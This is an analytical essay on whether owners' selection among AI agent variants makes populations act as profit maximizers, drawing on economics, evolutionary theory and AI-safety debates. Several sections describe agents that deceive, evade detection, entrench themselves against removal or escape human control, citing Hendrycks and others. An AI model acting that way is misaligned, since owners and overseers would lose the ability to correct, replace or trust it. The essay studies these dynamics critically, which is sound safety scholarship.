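# Market selection over AI model variants and profit-maximizing behavior

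## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks such as answering customers, negotiating prices or writing software with little supervision. A firm can choose among many versions of an agent, called variants, which differ in the underlying model, the fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's weights after its main training), the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every task) and the surrounding software. The owner, whom economists call the "principal", is the person or firm that deploys an agent, collects what it earns and can change or replace it. Market selection over variants occurs when owners keep and copy the variants that earn well and drop those that earn badly.

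The claim is that market selection among AI model variants can make deployed agents behave, as a population, as if they were maximizing profit, even if each one acts on habits learned from human writing and none has ever aimed at profit. It combines work from several fields. In economics, Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets could have a similar effect on firms. Another part comes from evolutionary biology, and most of the rest from writers on AI safety.

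1. Agents trained on human writing act on human heuristics: rules of thumb and values, such as fairness or loyalty, that an agent follows without calculating their effect on profit.
2. Variants differ in how much they earn.
3. Owners can see the difference, from their accounts or from an A/B test, a trial in which users randomly get different versions so that the owner can compare the results.
4. Owners keep, copy and modify the best earners and retire the others.
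5. Therefore the population of deployed agents moves toward maximum profit, though no agent in it seeks profit.

Suppose a shop runs four variants of a sales agent, and they bring in $90, $100, $100 and $110 a day, an average of $100. The owner retires the one that earns $90 (perhaps because it talks customers out of buying things they don't need) and runs a second copy of the one that earns $110. The average rises to $105, though no agent has learned anything. Such a rise in average earnings through copying is population-level maximizing. It can happen without any explicit maximizer, meaning an agent that represents a goal such as profit and chooses its actions to get as much of it as possible. Copying alone can never lift the average above the $110 that the best existing variant earns, which is why the fourth premise includes the word "modify".

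Biologists' terms fit the shop fairly well. Selection is any process that keeps and copies some variants more than others because of how they perform. A variant's fitness is the rate at which owners keep and copy it, and heredity is the degree to which its copies or descendants behave as it did. Software's clearest advantage over animals or firms is in heredity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that artificial intelligences could reproduce almost instantly, and that their copies would be identical to the original and need no time to mature.

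The premise about human heuristics rests on how language models learn. In a keynote to the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge observed that values such as kindness, duty and honor are largely things people put into words and teach one another, so a model that learns from human text absorbs them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and so makes them more likely, has not removed them. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) noted in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that current models still behaved much as their first training on text would lead one to expect, and fell well short of the highest reward available to them, partly because they never found many of the tricks that would have earned it. They also predict that imitation will influence models less as developers train harder on results, so the premise could stop being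 true.

### Executing adaptations and maximizing fitness

The idea that a creature can serve an end without pursuing it comes from evolutionary psychology. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Taste, the standard example, still follows a rule that worked when calories were scarce. People who get too many calories and too few vitamins don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, as they would if taste adjusted to maximize reproduction.

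Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out the mechanism in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Before the twentieth century, no human being had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of one's genes that one passes on, including those passed on through relatives. Brains instead had rewards that were closely tied to behavior and only distantly correlated with reproduction. An animal that eats sugary food in the fall stores fat, survives the winter on it, and mates in spring, but it doesn't need to know any of this because the food tastes good. When human ancestors later became able to reason about consequences, they used the new ability to get more of the old rewards, such as food, sex, status and allies. This is why people use contraception, which makes no sense for a creature whose goal is offspring. Bostrom adds that anyone who wanted as many descendants as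 possible would be donating to sperm or egg banks, which hardly anyone feels the urge to do.

A sales agent that will not lie about a warranty is roughly like a person with a sweet tooth. The agent follows a rule that may or may not increase profit in its particular shop, just as the person has a taste that may or may not help them reproduce. The analogy is loose in one respect. The human sweet tooth spread because it once aided reproduction, whereas the agent's honesty came from imitating people and may never have increased this owner's profit. On the argument's own terms, then, a population of new agents starts out less well fitted to its market than early humans were to their surroundings, so selection has more to change.

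Some writers doubt that AI agents will stay adaptation executers for long. Yudkowsky argues that humans lack an explicit fitness goal because natural selection changes existing machinery a little at a time and cannot redesign it, whereas a human engineer could give an agent the goal explicitly and let it work out everything else from there. Bostrom thought even biological evolution might produce such a goal, since humans would probably evolve either a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control if technology and society somehow stopped changing. Mallen and Shlegeris offer an argument from machine learning. An agent with a separate heuristic for each situation does badly in a new one, even if it could work out what would score well there, so training on varied tasks pushes it toward a more general motive. They add that if training uses only a few kinds of reward,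 a collection of narrow motives might do just as well.

### The dream time

The economist Robin Hanson had already asked whether values that don't help their holders survive or reproduce can last under competition, though he was writing about people. *This is the Dream Time* (2009) describes the present as a brief, odd era in which humans are rich enough to hold false beliefs and "non-adaptive values that matter". Average wealth has risen only because income has grown faster than population, and Hanson thinks that cannot last. If income doubled every century, after a million years it would have grown by a factor of about 10^3000, and the galaxy holds only some 10^70 atoms. Meanwhile, groups that have many children, such as the Hutterites, outgrow the rest. Hanson expects population to catch up and incomes to fall back toward subsistence unless a strong central authority prevents it. Near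 subsistence, people could no longer live long and well while acting on values that do nothing for their survival or their descendants, so behavior would become adaptive again.

For a firm's agents, the equivalent of subsistence is a thin profit margin. An owner with comfortable profits can keep a scrupulous agent that passes up some profit, but an owner whose rivals have cut their prices to cost may not be able to. If Hanson's essay applies to AI variants, human heuristics that lose money would last as long as owners can afford them. Looking back on the essay in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), Hanson wrote that he had noticed how far selection pressures had fallen but had not thought much about how hard and painful it might be to raise them again. Bostrom described a possible extreme in a scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", where the fittest way of life is ceaseless, repetitive labor and the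 things people enjoy for their own sake become rare or vanish. He thought nobody could rule this out, but he did not predict it.

Millidge's keynote offers a counterargument. Plankton compete about as ruthlessly as anything in nature, yet they have stayed enormously diverse. He also argues that competition produced human kindness and fairness, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and anger at cheats sustains the cooperation. He says this requires parties that have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember each other's conduct, and can't calculate every case from scratch. An agent that could work out exactly when cheating would benefit it would have no use for a rule against cheating. Framing the question around these conditions seems better, because it separates heuristics that competition would keep from those it would eliminate. For example, honesty about warranties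 may well make money for a shop with regular customers but lose money for a stall that sells to each tourist only once.

### Choosing, prompting and fine-tuning

An owner who wants more profit from a set of agents can choose among finished variants, rewrite the system prompt, or fine-tune on results. Choosing among variants is selection in the plain sense, and it requires only a ranking by earnings. It works even if the owner doesn't understand why the best variant earns what it does and the variants have no information that they are being compared.

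Rewriting the prompt can be either selection or design. If a firm drafts twenty prompts more or less at random, runs them all and keeps the one that earns the most, that is selection, and the copies inherit the prompt. It is design if a manager reads transcripts, notices that the agent gives refunds too freely and adds a sentence forbidding it. If the manager instead adds "maximize profit", the manager has given the agent that goal, and the conclusion that no agent seeks profit no longer applies.

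Fine-tuning on results optimizes a model directly toward a target. The training procedure calculates how to change each of the model's weights to raise the score, then makes those changes. In a talk summarized in Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026), the researcher Mani Hamidi separated "selectionist" from "instructional" learning and called this sort of training instructional, even when two networks train against each other and the standard each must meet keeps changing. Mallen and Shlegeris, however, call reinforcement learning a selection process, because it strengthens whichever patterns inside a model produced rewarded behavior. Their usage is reasonable for what happens inside one model. For the argument about markets, it is safer to distinguish selection from fine-tuning, because an agent fine-tuned on earnings may come to represent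 earnings as a goal. The argument would then predict behavior correctly but be wrong about agents that never seek profit.

In practice, owners combine these methods. The independent writer Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes many systems as two nested loops: a fast inner learner that optimizes a possibly misguided target, and a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or death, that depends on real results. A firm might fine-tune its agent on thousands of customer ratings a day but find out only at the end of the year whether highly rated agents made money. *The Roots of Rationality*, a paper on how agents come to behave adaptively, draws a similar distinction between processes within an individual (thinking, learning, development) and processes across a population, which include market selection as well as cultural and genetic evolution. The distinction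 is less clear if agents go on learning after release. A comment on Mallen and Shlegeris's Alignment Forum essay raised that case, in which selection continues throughout deployment and a prediction about an agent's motives has to be tied to a particular time.

### Agents that obey their owners

Much work on AI safety is about whether an agent does what its developer or owner intends. The market argument would apply even if every agent did. Suppose one insurer tells its agent to treat claimants generously, another tells its agent to pay the least the law allows, and both agents obey. If the second insurer can then charge lower premiums, it takes the first one's customers, and the typical insurance agent becomes stingier.

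Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a general case of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. As AI systems take over the work, that hidden dependence on people weakens. Owners who hold back, for instance by insisting on close human oversight, fall behind owners who don't. Where an incentive already rewards harm, AI systems may follow it more effectively than people did. The paper concludes that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". It covers the loss of human influence over society as a whole, and selection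 over agent variants would be one channel for that loss. It reasons from incentives and does not measure how strong the displacement is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined one reply to this argument in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?" The reply relies on what Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever their ruthless competitors do and differ only in how they spend the proceeds. For example, a kind owner could run the stingy insurance agent and give the profits away. That might preserve the owner's values, but the agent would still have lost its human heuristics. Carlsmith also lists cases where the assumption fails, including values that restrict the means people will use, such as a refusal to lie, cheat or steal. Many of the human heuristics in the first premise are restrictions of this kind.

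Two objections remain, each to a different step of the argument. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, deny that owners select for profit alone. They argue that AI systems are selected by people with foresight, who may want docility and obedience and can get them even in a ruthless market, much as dog breeders did. In a shorter version of the paper, they accept that the market weeds out unsuccessful AIs and preserves the best, but they reject AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's inference that the survivors will tend to be selfish and deceptive. They would share his alarm only about AIs that reproduce without human supervision. The second objection grants that owners select on profit but denies that this produces profit maximizers. What spreads may instead be a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it occurs together with the trait being selected. The best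 short statement of this objection is in Mallen and Shlegeris's essay: "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". The argument's proponents and critics disagree about whether selection can work on agents that know nothing of it, whether recommender systems, which companies have long tuned to hold users' attention, are a sound precedent, how strong and how fast selection on earnings can be, and whether human heuristics survive it.

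## The case that selection alone makes a population maximize profit

Economists first made the argument about firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian wanted to keep most of the predictions of standard economics without assuming that a firm picks whichever action will bring it the most profit. He thought this assumption made no sense under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. If one action earns more on average but could lose a great deal, while another earns less on average and varies little, nobody can say in advance which one maximizes profit. Afterwards, however, the accounts show which firms made money. Firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their reasoning or motives.

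In his best-known illustration, thousands of travelers drive out of Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, because drivers on the other roads will run out of gas. The travelers who keep going are only lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise or farsighted. If the stations move to another road, some of the travelers stranded there can drive on, so the traffic moves too, even though no traveler has changed course.

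An owner who uses accounts to decide which variants to keep can have the same effect as the gas stations. Suppose a lender deploys several hundred variants of a debt-collection agent, which range from very lenient to very harsh because of accidents of training and prompting. Moderately firm agents collect the most, and the lender renews only those. A year later, the remaining agents would look as if someone had calculated the best degree of firmness, even though nobody had.

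Alchian also saw that interviews with individual firms therefore can't refute a prediction about the population. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells an economist that he hasn't cut his workforce in response. The average firm can still end up using less labor for each machine, because firms that already used little labor now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The same applies to AI agents. If the price of computing doubled, the surviving agents might be the ones that reason briefly, even if no agent had shortened its reasoning. And the population could be moving toward profit maximization even if a researcher read every agent's reasoning and found no thought of profit.

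Selection can work only if firms behave differently, and random behavior can supply that variety. Alchian points out that if enough people bet blindly at a racetrack, someone will pick the winner of all eight races. He started with this extreme case, though he did not believe businesses really act at random, to show how much the environment could do on its own. He then added people who imitate successful firms and try things out. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Some innovation is accidental, since a firm that copies a rival badly may find something better.

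### From survival to maximum profit

Alchian claimed only that surviving firms make some profit and do better than their actual rivals. A year later, Stephen Enke went further. In a passage quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), he argued that under active competition, only firms that have come close to the best possible position, by luck or by skill, survive in the long run. He concluded that economists can then predict totals "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits."

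Falling prices would explain why competition has this effect. Suppose three firms sell the same customer-support service, and resolving one request costs them $1.00, $1.10 and $1.30. At a price of $1.50 all three make money, and even the firm with the highest costs could last for years. But the firm with the lowest costs earns the most on each request and can expand. As it adds capacity the price falls, and at $1.05 it is the only one still covering its costs. A firm then has to do about as well as the best firm in the market to survive.

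Milton Friedman made the argument in 1953 while defending economists against the charge that their assumptions were unrealistic. He wrote that the cause of a firm's behavior could be "anything at all—habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot." A firm that happens to act as a well-informed maximizer would prospers and gains the resources to expand, while any other firm loses resources and can last only as long as someone outside keeps adding more. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) calls this the extreme form of the argument and Alchian's version much milder. "Habitual reaction" fairly describes what a language model learns from human text, so Friedman's version also covers AI agents that act on human heuristics.

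Friedman said little about how resources move from one firm to another. Sidney Winter, later working with Richard Nelson, studied the simplest way, in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits. If two firms each start with $1 million and reinvest everything they make, one earning 10 percent a year and the other 4 percent, they have about $6.7 million and $2.2 million after twenty years. The better earner's share of their combined capital rises from half to three-quarters, although neither firm has failed or learned anything. In Nelson and Winter's 1982 model, as Blume and Easley describe it, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. The same kind of firm is therefore always the fittest, and in the long run the industry looks as if firms were maximizing profit. Both assumptions help the argument, because a practice that is profitable at today's prices may become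 unprofitable when prices change.

Selection can also work through outside investors, and this can be faster. If investors forecast correctly and can trade claims on every possible future event (economists call such markets complete), they will never fund a firm that fails to maximize profit. Blume and Easley remark that selection would then be trivial and instant, since such a firm would never produce anything. A company that divides a computing budget among its agents is in a similar position if its forecasts are accurate.

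A mathematical result about traders in financial markets also supports the argument. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, each trader follows a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among assets, and the rule need not have any rational basis. If one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth in that trader's share of total wealth, that trader ends up with all the wealth, and prices settle where they would be if no one else were trading.

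A small betting game works the same way. Two programs bet all their money on every toss of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and they divide the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side. One program always puts 60 percent of its money on heads and 40 percent on tails. The other splits its money evenly. If they start with equal sums and 120 of the first 200 tosses come up heads, the first program will hold about 98 percent of the money. It needs no information about the coin's bias or its opponent to do this.

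### The arithmetic of shares

The betting game, the growing firms and the copied agents all follow one formula. Let a variant's share be the fraction of all deployed agents that belong to it, and let its fitness be the number of copies running next month for each copy running now. Then:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

Dividing by the average keeps the shares adding up to one. It also means a variant can lose share while its numbers grow, if the others grow faster. In the formula, an agent's motives and beliefs affect its variant's share only by changing how many copies owners run.

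George Price, working in London around 1970, found a more general equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population:

average fitness × change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change in trait during copying)

In symbols, this is w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz), where w is fitness, z is the trait, a bar marks an average, Δ marks a change, and E is an average across the old population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much fitness and the trait rise and fall together. It is the average, across variants, of the difference from average fitness multiplied by the difference from the average trait.

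The shop in the opening example illustrates each term. Its four agents earned $90, $100, $100 and $110 a day, and the owner retired the worst and ran a second copy of the best. Their fitnesses were therefore 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1. The worst agent was 1 below average in fitness and $10 below average in earnings, and the best was 1 above and $10 above, so the product is 10 for each. The product for each of the other two is zero. The average of the four products is 5, so average earnings rise by $5, to $105.

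The last term in Price's equation accounts for differences between an agent and its copies. It is zero if the copies earn exactly what the original earned. If the two copies of the best agent compete for the same customers and earn $106 each, each earns $4 less than the original did. Averaged over the original four agents, the loss is $2, so average earnings rise only to $103.

Without that term, the equation takes the form that Yudkowsky gives in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), in which the change in the average trait equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, or fitness divided by the average fitness. Yudkowsky notes that a gene that saved a whole species from extinction would not spread, because it would help every member equally and so leave their relative fitness unchanged. Similarly, an AI agent whose honesty made customers trust all AI agents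 more would gain no market share from that trust, because its dishonest rivals would benefit just as much.

The equation gives a striking result when the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. So if every variant's fitness stays the same and copies are exact:

rise in average fitness = variance of fitness ÷ average fitness

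This is a simple form of a theorem in biology named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. Variance is never negative, so under these conditions selection can never lower average fitness, and it keeps raising it until all the remaining variants are equally fit.

Suppose three variants start with 100 copies each and grow by 0, 5 and 10 percent a month. If owners spend each variant's profits on running more of it, as the firms in Winter's mechanism do, these growth rates are also rates of profit. Average fitness at the start is 1.05 and the variance is about 0.00167, so the formula predicts that average growth will rise by about 0.16 percentage points in the first month, from 5 to 5.16 percent. The share equation, worked through month by month, gives the rest:

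| Month | Share of the 0% variant | Share of the 5% variant | Share of the 10% variant | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 17% | 30% | 53% | 6.8% |
| 24 | 7% | 23% | 70% | 8.1% |
| 48 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 9.4% |

After two years the owners are running 100 copies of the slowest variant, about 323 of the middle one and about 985 of the fastest. No agent has changed, and no owner has retired a copy. The slowest variant has fallen from a third of the population to 7 percent because owners had no reason to run more of it. The average rises more slowly as the fastest variant takes over, because less variance remains. By month 24 it is rising by only 0.09 points a month. It will approach 10 percent and rise no further unless someone introduces a better variant.

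The equations are true by definition once someone has measured fitness, so people can only dispute what goes into them. Rising average fitness implies rising average profit only if owners copy variants largely because of what they earn, and variants that earned well last month tend to earn well next month.

### Why the argument may fit software better than firms

The argument about firms is weakest in requiring that earnings persist. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions would have to hold for selection to produce the behavior of profit-maximizing firms. According to Gojon (2023), Winter doubted how far Alchian's account of survival could vindicate the standard results of economic theory. One difficulty is that a firm can act profitably without having a rule that reliably produces profitable actions. A firm that set the right price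 by luck this year has more money next year, but it is no more likely than other firms to set the right price again. Growth reliably rewards good behavior only if something inside the firm keeps producing it as the firm expands.

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection about inheritance. Much of a company's character comes from its leading people, and a company can't copy its chief executive when it spins off a subsidiary. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection can build on no more than about four generations of success, because earlier advantages have been lost. For example, if each generation keeps half of its parent's advantage, about 6 percent is left after four. DNA, by contrast, is copied with roughly one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be intact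 when another gene comes to depend on it.

Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy makes the companies we see more competent than they would otherwise be. He compares this to the survival of stars. A star that happens to burn for a long time is more likely to be in the sky when someone looks up, but that doesn't make later stars burn longer. In his view, people design the complicated parts of a company, and bankruptcy adds only a little more information about which designs work.

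Inheritance is easier for software than for firms, because an owner can copy a model's weights, system prompt and surrounding code without error. The copy keeps whatever made the original variant profitable, even if nobody knows what that was. A firm imitating a successful rival has to guess which of the rival's habits matter.

Copies can still diverge if they learn from experience. Carl Shulman discussed this problem for emulations, which are hypothetical computer models of individual human brains. Copies of a saved emulation would start with the same motives and loyalties, but different experiences might change their values. He proposed that the copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, before they had diverged much. Owners of today's agents can do something similar by clearing an agent's memory or restoring a saved version, which keeps the last term of Price's equation small.

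Exact copying also helps to separate skill from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. So a company may survive for a long time through luck alone, and nobody can rerun its history to check. But the owner of an AI agent can run the same agent ten thousand times with different customers. If it still earns more than other agents, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

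But copying can be too exact for selection to work. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-replicating machines so that changing a single bit would scramble everything. Such machines would hardly evolve, because they would not differ. He stresses that Price's equation depends on covariance, not correlation, so the size of the differences matters. If one agent earns $100.00 a day and another $100.01, an owner who always picks the better one gains almost nothing. Selection cannot act on a million copies of one agent with one prompt, so the variety has to come from owners and developers who try different models, prompts and fine-tuning.

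Yudkowsky's full list of requirements is demanding. Replicators must differ substantially in their traits and in how much they reproduce, and their traits must stay correlated with their reproduction. Inheritance must be faithful over long periods, new individuals must often make up a large part of the population, and all this must continue through many rounds. AI agents clearly meet the inheritance requirement, but whether they meet the others depends on what their owners do.

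However, he was describing what it takes to build something as intricate as an eye without a designer. The claim about profit requires much less, because developers have already built capable agents and owners only have to choose among them. Choosing the best of eight variants takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers, and choosing the best of a thousand takes about ten. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of tiny self-copying machines, each with a circuit that stops it from copying forever. If one machine loses the circuit, its descendants can overrun everything after a single step of selection, without any complicated new parts. Similarly, if a rare variant already lacks some scruple that reduces profit, a single round of copying could make it common.

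### Variation, retention and copying in AI

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks applied this reasoning to AI. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to ideas, products or programs.

Hendrycks argues that variation should be plentiful because customers want different things. An army, a company seeking profit and a person who wants an assistant will each adapt a model to their own purposes, and some will impose weaker limits on it than others. The second condition, which he calls retention, does not require exact copying. A developer who changes an old model a little retains most of it, and even one who trains a new model from scratch usually reuses designs, data and training environments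 that worked before.

Traits can also pass between competitors. In his example from web browsers, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread without Google copying anything. The third condition, that variants spread at different rates, holds because people adopt AI systems that are more accurate or cheaper, and competitors imitate those systems.

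Hendrycks concludes that selection on AI is certain to occur and that only its strength is in question. He expects it to be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if companies or countries compete hard. He counts an owner's choice of the most competitive agent as natural selection, arguing that competition largely dictates the choice. He seems right that some selection will occur, but that conclusion is weak on its own. In 2007, when a writer predicted that limited resources and competition would always produce selection pressure, Yudkowsky objected to this kind of reasoning by asking how much pressure there would be.

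Hendrycks's main thesis is bolder. He argues that selection will favor selfish AI, and he calls behavior selfish when it spreads an AI system's own information at the expense of people, whether or not the system intends it. One of his arguments compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time. It does as well as the first in most cases, and better in the rare case when a violation would benefit it and nobody would notice. He expects similar advantages for agents that deceive people, gain power, or make themselves hard to shut down.

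The comparison of the two agents also supports the claim about profit, since an agent with more options can earn at least as much as the other if it chooses well and escapes penalties. But this claim requires only that owners copy the variants that earn more and that the copies keep earning, so the variants need not be selfish. An honest, obedient agent with no tendency to preserve itself could take over a market if it were the best at the job. Hendrycks lists real usefulness among the traits likely to spread.

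His definition makes the two claims look more similar than they are. He says an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often being selfish, even if it has no idea what a human being is. A great many profitable agents would be selfish by that definition, but it doesn't follow that they would lie to their owners or resist being switched off.

The two claims can even conflict. Suppose one agent earns $110 a day and is easy to replace, while another earns $100 but is so entangled in the company's systems that removing it would be very expensive. An owner who could choose freely would keep the first. If the second survives because it is hard to remove, it is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, and average earnings are lower than they could have been. The more an agent's survival depends on traits like this, the less the population behaves as if it were maximizing its owners'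 profit.

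## The case that owners select AI agents for more than profit

Owners decide which AI agents to copy, so they can reject the most profitable one if they dislike how it behaves. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this point in *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. When people do the selecting, the traits that spread depend on what those people want. Dog breeders, for example, often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now meek and obedient.

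### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have fully qualified so far, because companies decide which ones to build, release and retire. GPT-5, for example, came from OpenAI's decisions rather than from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

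Animals that escape this control go feral. Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's alarm only about AI systems that escape it too. They also warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Some breeders deliberately bred vicious dogs, and an army that kept whichever AI systems killed most effectively would also be domesticating those systems.

To judge how closely AI development resembles evolution in the wild, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", an abstract space that places evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals are copied and whether specialized parts handle reproduction, as eggs and sperm do in animals. They also include how smooth the fitness landscape is (roughly, whether a small change in traits makes only a small difference to success) and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics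 rather than luck. Populations that score high on all of these are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and the rest are more or less marginal.

AI development looks marginal in two further respects. Most animals inherit their traits only from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow from rivals and older models, so lines of descent mix. Developers also make large changes at once, because they partly understand what they are changing. Boudry and Friederich think it matters most that intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct variation, by choosing what to try, or selection, by choosing what to keep. Boudry and Friederich think selection matters more, because even random changes will produce a docile population if the person choosing among them wants docility.

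They add that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix. That seems right for complex adaptations, which build up slowly, but the claim about profit doesn't depend on lineages staying separate. If a firm copies a rival's lucrative system prompt, average earnings rise at once.

Boudry and Friederich take from Darwin a distinction between methodical and unconscious selection. In methodical selection, a breeder works toward a result planned in advance. In unconscious selection, people simply favor certain animals, and the breed changes without anyone intending it. An owner who retires the lowest-earning agent every month is selecting unconsciously, because the owner applies foresight only to the accounts. If the top earner got there by talking pensioners into insurance they don't need, next year's agents will do more of that, whether or not the owner would have approved. The domestication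 argument therefore establishes that owners can select for honesty or docility, but whether they will depends on what they look at and what they can afford.

### Airliners and reactors

Boudry and Friederich consider whether a ruthless market might leave owners no choice about which AI agents they select, and they look to two older technologies for an answer. One is aviation, which has become much safer despite fierce competition among airlines. The industry investigates every accident thoroughly, and airlines use their safety records to attract passengers. Neglecting safety can put an airline out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

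Nuclear power now has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy of any source, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards.

Airlines and nuclear reactors support different conclusions. Passengers want to arrive alive and crashes make the news, so a safe airline earns more. Selection for profit happens to produce good conduct there, so the case doesn't show owners sacrificing earnings. Reactors come closer to showing that, because regulators imposed standards that made them safer at a financial cost. But Boudry and Friederich also cite analysts who think those standards went too far and held back the industry's growth. If equally costly rules applied to only some AI agents, those agents could lose their customers.

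In a more recent aviation case, by contrast, a committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the 737 MAX's schedule at the expense of safety. Two of the planes had crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Airlines and passengers could not see the flaw in the flight-control software in time to take their business elsewhere.

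Many of an AI agent's faults are similarly hard to see. Boudry and Friederich concede that nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in countless ways that its makers may not anticipate. They reply that wide use also brings more testing and more users with their own requirements. As for opacity, breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. This sometimes caused harm, as when a potato variety turned poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion concerns only selfishness. They argue that not knowing how a product works makes it riskier but doesn't give it a drive to dominate. An owner who selects the agent that earns the most, without knowing how it does so, still risks choosing one with a hidden and harmful fault.

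### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels responded to the argument in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it. Müller said in an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolving AI systems "will be particularly hard to control."

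One of their ecosystems is Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites that lived off those parasites. The three authors think some current AI research is slowly moving toward such conditions, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered that people chose the coding tests that determine which of those agents reproduce, so the system is still a tool for selective breeding. The essay is the long version of his PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", and also ran in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

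Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also criticized the comparison with farm animals. They argued that people bred animals for traits like fur color or the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether anyone can control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control animals. Boudry replied that chess programs have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak for commercial agents, because a chess program's ability is confined to the board, while a good sales agent is good at influencing people and could influence its owner too.

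They next argued that nobody is in overall charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions spread. Boudry answered that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the crops of the Middle Ages, and he thinks this variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all converge on one type. That is a fair reply about selfishness, but it works much less well for profit, because businesses share a preference for it, just as farmers with different tastes would all grow big apples if every buyer paid by weight.

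The three authors added that selection happens in stages. A developer may select for docility, then platforms select for engagement, attackers for offensive capability, and markets for "time-to-market over safety". Boudry agreed that this happens but denied that it amounts to blind evolution. In his example, tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, and the harm came from people seeking profit. He is right that cigarettes never escaped human control. But the example counts against the claim that owners select for more than profit, because the tobacco companies controlled their product completely and used that control to make it earn more.

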